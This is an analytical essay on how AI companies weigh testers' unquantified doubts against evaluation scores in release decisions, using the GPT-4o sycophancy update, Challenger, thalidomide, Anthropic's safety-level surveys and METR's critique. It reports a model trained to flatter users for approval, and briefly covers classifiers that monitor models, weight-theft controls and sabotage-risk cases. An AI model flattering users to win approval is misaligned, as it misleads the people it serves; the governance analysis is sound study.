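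Chang and colleagues attribute the effect largely to ease of comparison. People can easily see that 75 out of 100 is better than 25 out of 100, and by how much. When the researchers replaced those scores with 51 out of 68 and 23 out of 92, the same proportions, participants no longer favoured the attribute given in numbers. An earlier paper, *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, describes a more general tendency to weight an attribute by how easy it is to evaluate. Chang and colleagues also found that the effect was stronger in people who felt comfortable with numbers, while actual skill with numbers made no detectable difference. If that carries over to technology companies, their leaders may be more prone to the effect than most people.

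The effect may not be the same size in a release decision, because the participants were members of the public making quick choices for small or imaginary stakes, without colleagues to argue with. More importantly, the numbers and the words in these experiments conveyed much the same information, so any shift in choices between the two formats was a bias. A trial with thousands of users conveys more about what those users like than "It felt slightly off" does, and an executive may be right to give the tester's remark less weight on that point. The experiments show that format alone can add to the weight of a score, but not how much it contributed to OpenAI's decision.

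A tester can change how a doubt is presented. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* reports the researchers' advice to stress the magnitude of whatever one cannot quantify. The phrase "felt slightly off" instead made the concern sound small.

### What the company rewards

OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation to consider at the meeting, and bias during the meeting can't explain why. Economists would look for the cause in what the company rewarded its staff for doing in the months before.

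*Multitask principal–agent analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer (the principal) who wants a worker (the agent) to do several things but can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

The model treats attention as a single resource that the worker divides among tasks. Pay equals αx + β, where x is the measured result, α the bonus per unit of it and β a fixed wage. People don't mind working up to a point, so a worker on a fixed wage still does some work and is willing to divide attention among tasks as the employer asks. Suppose one task can't be measured, but the work is worthless without it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best α is then zero, because any bonus on the measured task would draw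 all the worker's attention away from the unmeasured one.

Suppose a launch team willingly supplies ten units of attention, spending five on improving the model's scores and five on looking for faults that no score captures. If the value of the result is the product of the two amounts, it is 25. The company then introduces a bonus for higher scores, and the team increases its attention to 12 units. In the strict model, it puts all 12 into the scores, so the value is 12 × 0 = 0. Real employees have consciences, so suppose instead that they put ten units into the scores and keep two for the hidden faults. The value is then 20, a fifth less than before the bonus, but a manager who looks only at the scores will think the bonus worked.

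The result depends on strong assumptions. If looking for hidden faults were useful but not essential, some bonus could be worth paying. The theory also concerns pay. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which users returned had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, but they don't report whether anyone's pay depended on it. The model probably still applies to some extent, because promotions and praise can direct attention much as a bonus does.

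A reward signal in AI training works like a bonus. When OpenAI trained GPT-4o, it added a signal that rewarded users' approval, while the signal that restrained flattery lost influence. The finished model did more to win users' approval.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies besides paying for the neglected task. An employer can weaken the rewards for competing tasks, or give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. OpenAI had partly done the second, since Model Behavior was a separate team whose work included judging tone by hand. This gave somebody the time to notice that HH was off, but it could not make the people responsible for the launch act on what the team noticed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model doesn't cover that step, because it deals with how people divide their effort, not with whom a decision-maker believes.

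### Distrust and the demand for figures

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that quantitative rigour comes largely from political and social pressure. This differs from the usual explanation for the prestige of numbers, which is that they served the natural sciences well and other fields copied them. Experts can rely on judgement when outsiders trust them, but they adopt rules and calculations when they are under attack, because a critic can't easily dismiss those as personal opinion.

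Porter's (1996) main case in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. The Corps long worked within a patronage system, in which members of Congress wanted projects for their districts and did not look closely at the calculations. A 1936 law then required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs. Electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business, challenged the Corps's figures in public hearings and made it explain its assumptions. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, fought the Corps for more than a decade over a dam on the Kings River in California. The two agencies calculated benefits differently and got contradictory answers. To avoid more fights like this, the government moved towards uniform methods and brought in economists to apply them.

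In a later essay with the same title as his book, *Trust in numbers*, Porter stresses that the engineers took up the calculations reluctantly, and that once they claimed to decide by calculation, opponents could hold them to it. American accountants had a similar experience. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of their leaders argued that figures alone mislead and that the public needed an accountant's professional opinion of a company. They largely lost, because regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in the accounts without standard categories.

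Porter also observes that tacit knowledge works best in small, close-knit groups, while people who don't know each other can also use numbers. Members of Model Behavior could take a shared feeling seriously because they knew each other's record. Executives outside the team may have had no such basis for trusting it.

OpenAI's history fits this fairly well. In its early years, researchers needed to impress people with demonstrations such as the image generator DALL-E. In early 2023 Turley hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT, a step he remembers as controversial. By then OpenAI was rapidly hiring people from other technology firms. But a simpler explanation is that a product with millions of users needs usage figures, however much colleagues trust each other. Nothing in OpenAI's account shows that its executives distrusted the testers, and Porter studied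 public agencies and professions rather than colleagues in one company.

Porter's argument is more persuasive about what happens after the meeting, when an executive may have to justify a delay to investors or a release to a court. Good evaluation results give the executive a reason that outsiders can check, unlike testers' bad feelings. If he is right, more outside scrutiny could make companies rely more on figures, unless the people scrutinizing them also ask what the testers thought.

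### What numbers hold in check

Numbers are also useful when people don't trust each other, and anyone who wants testers to have more say has to account for this. Porter himself gives the example of income tax. If a government asked people to contribute their fair share, they would dwell on their hardships and on the good they already do. Wise officials might set fairer amounts than the rules do, but their decisions would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power. He makes the same point about welfare in Triple Canopy's interview *The Greatest Number*. Officials who allocate benefits by their own sense of need may favour people close to them, even without ill will, and the people who suffer most are those whom others see as different.

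Such excuses are easy to make in release decisions. If a tester's impression can outweigh a good score, a product head with a launch date to meet will want an impression to outweigh a bad one. A tester might also object more readily to a rival team's model. The hiring managers who overrode a job test presumably thought they had good reasons too, but the workers they hired left sooner.

Numbers give this protection only if somebody sets the method beforehand and the people with a stake in the result can't change it. On the Kings River, both agencies had numbers, but these didn't settle their dispute. OpenAI chose its own evaluations and decided that users' preferences in a short trial would count as a reason to launch. Porter writes that the appearance of routine calculation in accounting conceals "many surreptitious acts of judgment", and the same is true of release tests.

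A company could keep much of the protection by letting judgement stop a launch but not excuse a bad result. A model that failed a launch-blocking evaluation would stay blocked however good it felt to the people who tried it, and an expert's objection could still hold up a model that passed everything. The rule would do nothing about testers who object out of rivalry or habit, and it would produce more false alarms, so the company would still have to decide how much an objector must show before the launch stops.

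## Who has to prove what before a launch

Testers can rarely prove that a model is dangerous, and companies can rarely prove that it is safe, so the decision in many disputed releases depends on who has the burden of proof. In the invented example of the two testers, the probability of serious harm was 10.9% given the first tester's warning. A company that released only if it could show a probability below 1% would stop, while one that stopped only if harm was more likely than not would release, even if the two agreed completely about the evidence. Neither rule matches the calculation in that example, where delay was worthwhile when that probability was above 6.25%.

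### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Their managers reversed the advice before midnight. The shuttle broke apart soon after take-off, and all seven people on board died. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the accident, took testimony from the people who had argued about the launch.

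The engineers were worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between booster segments. Each joint had a primary ring and a secondary one behind it. At ignition the rings had to move into place within a fraction of a second. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, was fairly comfortable about the first 170 milliseconds but thought a good seal was much less likely between 170 and 330. Cold makes the rubber harder and the grease around it thicker, so he feared the rings would seal too late. He compared it to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

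Boisjoly also had physical evidence. On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Afterwards the engineers found jet-black grease between the rings, which showed that hot gas had passed the primary seal. The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly, who had inspected the hardware himself, replied that the colder launch had left far more soot. NASA asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber springs back. He could say only that conditions were moving "away from goodness in the current data base".

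Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Bob Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. Normally this would have been enough to stop the launch, because contractors had to certify that their parts were ready to fly. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, objected that no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints. Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and the new rule might keep the shuttle on the ground until April.

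Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided, without polling the engineers, to recommend launching.

Lund later told the commission how he came to change his mind. He had always had to show NASA that the boosters were ready, but that evening he found himself trying to show that they were not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He realised only days later that the roles had switched.

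No engineer could have proved before the Challenger launch that the seals would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, pointed out that five of the seals did not fail, so anyone who had "proved" beforehand that they would all fail would have been wrong. Brian Russell, who was a programme manager at Thiokol, explains in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* that the engineers were saying the cold significantly increased the risk, while NASA wanted them to show that the seals would fail.

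NASA had evidence on its side. In two tests at 30°F an O-ring had sealed, although in a test device rather than a real joint. Thiokol had also found that O-rings still sealed after pieces up to an eighth of an inch deep were cut out of them. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that NASA officials rejected the recommendation because the engineers' data "didn't hold together". They had a point about the proposed limit, because nobody knew of anything that went wrong at 52°F, only that it was colder than any launch so far.

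Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, could see why NASA disputed 53°F, so he argued instead that the motor had supposedly been qualified (tested and approved) only down to 40°F. Mulloy answered that this limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought that absurd, because so much propellant would barely cool even after hours of extreme cold. He didn't need to estimate the risk to make his argument, because if the conditions were outside the approved range, NASA would have to show that the boosters worked in them. An AI tester without a metric can sometimes make a similar argument by pointing out that the evaluations don't cover how people will use the model.

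Boisjoly accepted that managers could hear an engineer out and then decide, but in *Ethical Decisions* he called the private meeting an unethical forum for making the decision. Nobody had told the launch director, Gene Thomas, about the 53°F recommendation, and he testified that he would not have launched if he had known about it.

### Pressure or gradual acceptance

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position at NASA's urging, "in order to accommodate a major customer". The sociologist Diane Vaughan put less weight on pressure and more on what she called the normalization of deviance. In her account, people at NASA and Thiokol gradually accepted seal damage that the original design did not allow for.

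Much of the commission's own evidence fits her reading. By the end of 1982 NASA had classed the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In 1985, after damage to a secondary ring showed that a primary seal had failed, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. His project did not record O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it was never reported to senior managers through the anomaly system. Boisjoly had presented reasons for continuing to fly in normal conditions, so on the night of the teleconference he had to explain why damage that everyone had tolerated was now unacceptable.

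The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the main problem was pressure from a customer, NASA needed to protect the contractor's engineers during the final argument. If it was gradual acceptance of seal damage, the burden of proof had shifted long before, one waiver at a time, and whoever signed a waiver should have had to say how much damage would be too much. Both explanations can be true. Years of flying with damaged seals gave NASA its best argument, and Thiokol's managers were more willing to accept that argument because the company wanted to please NASA.

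In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing during launch. The design rules said that the external tank should shed no debris, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that debris had damaged Columbia on its first flight in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Foam strikes continued, and managers grew used to them. When engineers asked for images of the wing during the 2003 flight, they had to show that something was unsafe before managers would act. A commentary for Today described the mistake as treating a lack of evidence of danger as adequate proof of safety.

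### Why Frances Kelsey's doubts were enough

In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), received the drug company Merrell's application to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill. It was only the second application she had reviewed, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Her supervisors gave it to her because they expected no problems with a sleeping pill. The drug had shown no obvious side effects in tests and was already on sale in dozens of countries, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. Merrell was so confident that it had quietly distributed millions of tablets to doctors "for research purposes".

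Kelsey had no measurement of thalidomide's harm either, but the law did not require her to have one. A 1938 act required a sponsor to submit evidence that its drug was safe, according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping Watch*, so Kelsey only had to show that Merrell's evidence was inadequate. On 10 November 1960 she wrote to the company that its animal and human studies were incomplete and that it had not looked at long-term safety.

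Under the rules, a drug was approved automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Kelsey sent her letter just as that time ran out. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains that calling the application incomplete, without rejecting it, restarted the 60 days. Merrell had the burden of proof, but its drug would still have been approved if the reviewer had said nothing. A release process has the same weakness if it asks for objections by a deadline and treats silence as approval.

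Kelsey learned of reports from England that the drug caused peripheral neuritis, a form of nerve damage. In May 1961 she wrote to Merrell that the burden of proof "lies with the applicant" and complained that the company had known of this evidence but had not openly disclosed it. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that Merrell's Joseph Murray telephoned her superior, Ralph Smith, called the letter somewhat libelous and asked whether the agency might reconsider it. Smith said that the agency backed her.

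The nerve damage prompted Kelsey to ask for proof that thalidomide did not harm a fetus. Her earlier research on how pregnant animals and their embryos process drugs gave her reason to suspect it might, and she was right. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. But by the time she raised that question, she had already held up the drug for months because the studies were incomplete. Since the manufacturer had the burden of proof, an objector could stop a hazard that nobody had yet identified.

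At Thiokol, Boisjoly had identified the actual hazard and a mechanism, and he had photographs of earlier damage. He arguably had a stronger case than Kelsey did in November 1960, yet only she succeeded. Besides a favorable burden of proof, she had the right to refuse and a superior who supported her. These cases are famous because the doubters were right. A strict burden of proof also delays products that would have harmed nobody, and few people write histories of those delays. The two cases show that a rule about proof can decide an argument, but they don't show how strict the rule should be.

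### When a developer cannot rule out danger

Some AI developers have adopted a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic's policy defines AI Safety Levels (ASL), which are sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. A model needs the next level if it reaches a danger threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below that threshold.

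Anthropic used this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined that the model was dangerous enough to need that level. Anthropic explained in its report that Opus 4 had done clearly better than the previous model on key evaluations, so the company "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". The hazard was that the model might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

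The release went ahead, and Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the safeguards that the decision triggered. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the model's inputs and outputs, began blocking a narrow range of weapons-related material. The company offered rewards for finding ways around them. It also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. One limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so a thief would need longer to copy the weights and might be caught. The safeguards used some extra computing power and occasionally blocked legitimate questions.

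OpenAI has used a similar rule, rating some models "High" in its own framework as a precaution, without firm evidence that they had reached that level, and releasing them with the matching safeguards. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level, "Critical", for cyber risk. It later concluded that Astra had reached that level, and released the model with restricted cybersecurity functions. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

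Unlike Kelsey's doubts, which kept a drug off the market, these doubts changed the terms on which customers got a model. The milder consequence has one advantage, because a company will admit uncertainty more readily if that means giving up some computing power rather than the launch. The developer also still decides for itself whether it can rule out the danger, whereas Kelsey reviewed Merrell's application from outside the company.

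The rule works only if the next set of safeguards exists. Anthropic had begun preparing the ASL-3 safeguards before it needed them. But in February 2026 it wrote that it expected to need significantly stronger safeguards for its highest threshold for automated AI research, and that it had not yet worked them out in detail. If a company cannot rule out a danger and has no safeguards for it, the rule should stop the release.

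Later decisions suggest that uncertainty no longer always counts against the model. In its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was also below the threshold, and released Fable 5.1 with its existing biological safeguards. Both cases counted as below the threshold despite the uncertainty, whereas an uncertain case in 2025 had counted as above. The comparison isn't exact, because the thresholds differ and Anthropic had revised its policy in the meantime.

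### When staff opinion clears a model

Anthropic has also relied on staff opinion to show that a model is below a threshold. Before its survey on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, it ran a similar one for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The earlier survey covered 18 employees, most of them among its heaviest users of the coding tool Claude Code. Each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work.

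Before that survey, the company decided to treat the threshold as not crossed if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and the median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. None of the 18 participants thought the model had crossed the threshold. But the standard was lenient, since the result would still have counted in favour of release if eight of them had thought so.

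The survey for Opus 4.6 had no preset standard, because Anthropic meant it to inform the official who made the decision. *Section 2*, a set of published notes on the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results of a third survey. In the table, "scaffolding" means the software and tools that developers build around a model.

| Model | Staff surveyed | First answers on replacing an entry-level researcher |
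|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | None thought it could; two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2 already possible, 3 likely with three months of improvements, 11 unlikely |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 1 already possible; 4 gave a 50% chance with three months of scaffolding |

Anthropic reached its headline figure for Opus 4.6, none out of 16, only after contacting the five people who had at first answered otherwise. Some had given inconsistent answers, such as that the model could replace a researcher but could not handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic reported that each of the five had either been judging an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

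METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question as intended, so "none of the participants" was inaccurate. Anthropic had contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but warned that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a form.

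METR objected more strongly to the answer options. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

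The wording may have influenced the answers too. Respondents read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs on whether the model needed the next safety level, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubts that people can judge such things well, because its own randomized trials found that developers misjudge how much AI helps them. The question also covered only full automation, but research could still speed up dramatically if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

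METR nonetheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations, and said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on new models, similarly thought in *Claude Opus 4.6* that releasing the model was correct but that Anthropic's process was breaking down.

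After the third survey, Anthropic again concluded that its model could not automate research to a dangerous degree, though *Claude Mythos Preview*, another set of notes on that system card, records that it held this view with less confidence than ever. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz argues that the company should instead have asked whether the results ruled out the model being able to replace a junior researcher, and he thinks they did not. As in the teleconference, the dispute was about what had to be proved, with Anthropic asking whether the evidence showed that the model was over the threshold and Mowshowitz wanting evidence that it was under.

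The decision to release Opus 4.8 in May 2026 depended partly on that earlier conclusion. Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risks remained low. This shortcut is sensible if the judgement about Mythos Preview was right, but any error in that judgement carries over to Opus 4.8.

Expert opinion can also change a threshold. In one trial, biologists with doctorates used a model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical errors out of a possible 18, with fewer errors indicating a more dangerous model. Anthropic had regarded an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the figure to 1.8, after consulting experts who thought this better reflected the difficulty of turning a written protocol into laboratory work. The change made no difference for Opus 4.6,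 which averaged 6.6 errors. *Claude Mythos Preview* reports an average of 4.3 for Mythos Preview. If the trial and scoring were comparable, that average would have been below the old threshold but above the new one.

The experts may well have been right about laboratory work. But the change came shortly before a model reached the old level, and it made a warning harder to trigger. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, makes a similar complaint about a later change to a biological threshold. That change made the threshold strictly harder to reach, but Anthropic's system card called it a clarification.

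### Whether opinion in favour of release gets an easier test

OpenAI overruled unquantified opinion that favoured delaying the GPT-4o update, while Anthropic followed such opinion when it released Opus 4.6. The decisions involved different companies and different hazards, so the comparison doesn't prove that either company has a double standard.

There are fair reasons to demand less proof for a reassuring opinion. Most releases don't cause a catastrophe, so the base rate supports an expert who predicts that the next one won't. Anthropic also documented its survey, published the first answers and let METR criticize the method. The only safeguard that the threshold called for and Opus 4.6 lacked was a written case that the risk from the model's own misbehaviour was acceptable, and Anthropic's separate report on sabotage risk was meant to supply it.

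But a base rate is less useful when a model's usual tests have just failed to rule out a danger. Suppose the model had a 10% chance of being over the threshold. Suppose also that a staff survey would favour release 90% of the time if the model were under the threshold and 40% of the time if it were over. A favourable survey would then lower the chance from 10% to 4.7%. That is useful evidence, but 4.7% is still far too high to rule out a catastrophic harm.

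One way to check for a double standard is to reverse the answers. Suppose 11 of 16 testers objected to a release, and the company contacted only the other five, found that they had misunderstood the question or grown more worried, and announced that nobody supported the launch. A product head would call this process rigged. Contacting testers on both sides, or reporting the first answers as the main result, would remove the objection in both cases.

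Launching a model can produce evidence about whether the decision to launch was right. METR partly based its agreement about Opus 4.6 on months of customer use without credible reports that the model was automating dangerous research. Anthropic could not have had that evidence before the launch. If it had held the model back because employees were uneasy, there would have been no such record to show whether they were right.

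## Who has the power to stop a release

Unlike Frances Kelsey, who had the right to refuse a drug, a tester at an AI company can usually only advise. The people with formal authority decide whether to stop the release. If they nearly always follow the tester's advice, the tester has real authority over the decision, even though others formally make it.

### Why superiors follow advice

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior and a subordinate who have to choose a project. At first neither knows which projects are good, and some would be disastrous. Each can put effort into finding out. The superior's favourite project is worth B to her. The subordinate may prefer a different one, perhaps because it is easier to carry out or better for his career. On average, his favourite is worth αB to her, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well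 his interests match hers.

If the superior has learned what the projects are worth, she chooses her own favourite and ignores any other recommendation. If only the subordinate has learned, she can pick a project blindly, which risks disaster, do nothing, which is worth zero, or accept his recommendation, which is worth αB. She accepts it. If neither has learned anything, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

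E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − the cost of her own investigation

where E is the probability that she learns what the projects are worth and e is the probability that he does. Suppose she learns 30% of the time and he learns 50% of the time. In 35% of cases (0.7 × 0.5) he is the only one who knows, and his choice prevails. She keeps all the formal authority, but he has real authority over about a third of the decisions.

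In this model, conflicting interests lead to overruling indirectly, by giving the superior more reason to check. Her benefit from checking more is proportional to (1 − αe)B. If B is 100 and e is 0.5, lowering α from 0.8 to 0.2 raises that figure from 60 to 90, so she investigates more, knows more and overrules more often. The subordinate anticipates this and works less, because his knowledge gives him control only when she is uninformed. If the burden of his effort rises with its square, he halves his effort when the share of cases she decides on her own information rises from 30% to 65%. Executives who second-guess every safety finding may therefore receive fewer findings.

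### When the executive cannot check the evidence

Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the recipient can verify at once, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. A failed evaluation is hard information if an executive can have it rerun, while an unquantified judgement is soft information, at least until somebody turns it into a test.

In the basic model, the superior follows soft advice as readily as hard evidence because her alternative is worth nothing to her. An executive with a finished AI model and good scores has a better alternative, which is to launch. As a simple extension of the model, suppose the best possible decision is worth 100 to the executive and launching as planned is worth 60 on average. If the safety team's interests closely match the executive's, with α at 0.9, its advice is worth 90 and the executive should follow it. If α is 0.5, its advice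 is worth 50 and the executive should launch, even if the team knows just as much.

An executive can overrule a tester without thinking the tester incompetent. Because only the executive is responsible for revenue, the executive may suspect the tester of objecting too easily, and the tester may suspect the executive of being willing to launch anyway. Neither can settle the matter by looking at the evidence if the evidence is an impression.

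Aghion and Tirole mention a related limit to their result. If some of the projects a subordinate might recommend would lose money, an uninformed superior can withhold approval until the subordinate provides hard information that rules those projects out. An executive who demands a figure before agreeing to a delay uses formal authority in much the same way. A tester with only an impression can't meet that demand, just as Boisjoly couldn't when NASA asked him to quantify his concern about the cold.

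Executives may also believe they have information of their own. The user trial of the GPT-4o update had little bearing on the testers' concern, but it probably made the decision to overrule them feel informed.

In the model, time pressure makes superiors more likely to approve a proposal without much checking. The sooner a product will be obsolete, the sooner the superior stops investigating and accepts what the subordinate proposed. At a launch meeting, the proposal is usually the product head's plan to release, so haste would shift real authority from the tester to the product head. The economists also suggest, without modelling it formally, that a subordinate might delay an unwelcome proposal to leave less time for overruling it, and that superiors might therefore examine late proposals closely. Testers often get an AI model late, so their objections come late too, and an executive could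 mistake the delay for a tactic.

Early doubts may never reach the executive. In the model, a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from his superior's does better by withholding what he knows, because anything he reveals makes it easier for her to investigate and overrule him. A safety team that has lost several arguments could reasonably decide to raise nothing until it has a complete case, although raising a half-formed doubt early would leave more time to build a test.

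Superiors could solve some of these problems by giving the subordinate the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to do this mainly when the decision matters little to them or when they trust the subordinate to make it. The release of a flagship model matters a great deal to a chief executive, so the theory predicts that companies will ask safety teams for advice and keep the decision at the top.

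### Who decides at six companies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* fits that prediction. Staff test a model and compile the results in a report, along with any observations that should affect how people interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees, reviews the report and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. These leaders also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair. They can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by failing to finish its review. The document did not name the group's members, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

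OpenAI's board has more formal power. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse the executives' decisions. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* announced that the committee would become independent, with Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, as chair. Altman was no longer a member. The committee still gets its briefings on safety evaluations from the company's leadership. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that if the committee learns little on its own, it will mostly approve what the executives propose.

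These arrangements may be changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each move from research to internal deployment and then to release. It said decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. This wording doesn't commit OpenAI to consulting the group every time.

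Outsiders can't easily tell who used these powers in a given case. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the head of safety systems on why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but doesn't report whether the safety staff, the advisory group, Altman or the board made the decision.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety framework, jointly make the final decision on a release. Under the May 2025 version of that framework, they received reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and could draw on comments from inside and outside the company. Before deployment, they shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026.

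The Responsible Scaling Officer has a stronger position than OpenAI's advisory group, because the officer's duties include approving relevant training and deployment decisions. But the officer is also an insider. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* identifies him as Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief scientist. Kaplan can check technical claims that a less expert executive would have to take on trust, so he may find a tester's evidence more solid. Anthropic's other leaders also have good reason to trust his motives. But because he is so close to them, he is less likely to see a release very differently from the way they do.

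The table compares the decision chains at six companies. The entries for all but OpenAI follow *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which covers framework versions in force before 2026.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Can a judgement stop a release if no threshold is crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Board | It can prompt more tests or a recommendation to add safeguards, within the listed dangers |
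| Anthropic | Internal teams, through reports and comments | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No veto described; board and Trust receive the decision | It can trigger stricter safeguards if the company cannot rule out a listed danger |
| Google DeepMind | No specific body named | An "appropriate governance function" | No specific body named | Possible, since the company assesses risk "holistically", but no commitment |
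| Meta | Leaders from several disciplines, with outside experts "where relevant" | A leadership team | No board committee with a defined role | Experts can add new dangers to the list; no stop on judgement alone described |
| Microsoft | No advisory committee described | Designated senior executives | No board committee with a defined role | No rule described |
| xAI | No advisory committee described | Unclear | No board committee with a defined role | No rule described |

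Google DeepMind's framework used to be clearer about who makes decisions. The second version named three councils, including an AGI Safety Council, and the third replaced them with an unspecified "governance function". The councils may still do the same work, but an employee who disagrees with a release can no longer learn from the framework whom to persuade.

### Whether a doubt has to fit a category

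At OpenAI, a doubt is easiest to bring to the Safety Advisory Group when it concerns a danger the framework already tracks, such as help with biological weapons. The group reaches a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, including how sound the tests are. It can also ask for what the company calls a deep dive, which may involve expert red teaming, consultations or laboratory studies. The framework therefore gives testers grounds to object if they can explain why a reassuring score is unreliable, even if they have no competing score.

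OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, is more favourable still. It records that OpenAI takes a precautionary approach to dangers it cannot rule out, and commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. It also calls for a holistic judgement on whether a model has crossed a threshold, so an expert's doubt can count there too. However, crossing a threshold does not by itself prevent a release, as OpenAI showed with GPT-6 Astra.

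It is harder for a doubt about any other danger to stop a release. To become a tracked category under the Preparedness Framework, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. The requirement that a danger be measurable suits a system built on thresholds, but it excludes the dangers for which a company depends most on judgement. A harm that builds up slowly, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, is also unlikely to meet the last of these criteria.

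The framework did not cover the GPT-4o update. It applies to updates to an existing model only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability or change the conditions of use so much that earlier reports no longer apply, and a change in tone does neither. OpenAI had also just moved persuasion out of the framework and into its general policies on model behaviour. The testers who thought version HH felt off would therefore have had no obvious way to raise it with the Safety Advisory Group. Their objection went through the ordinary product process, which had no rule comparable to the one about dangers that the company cannot rule out.

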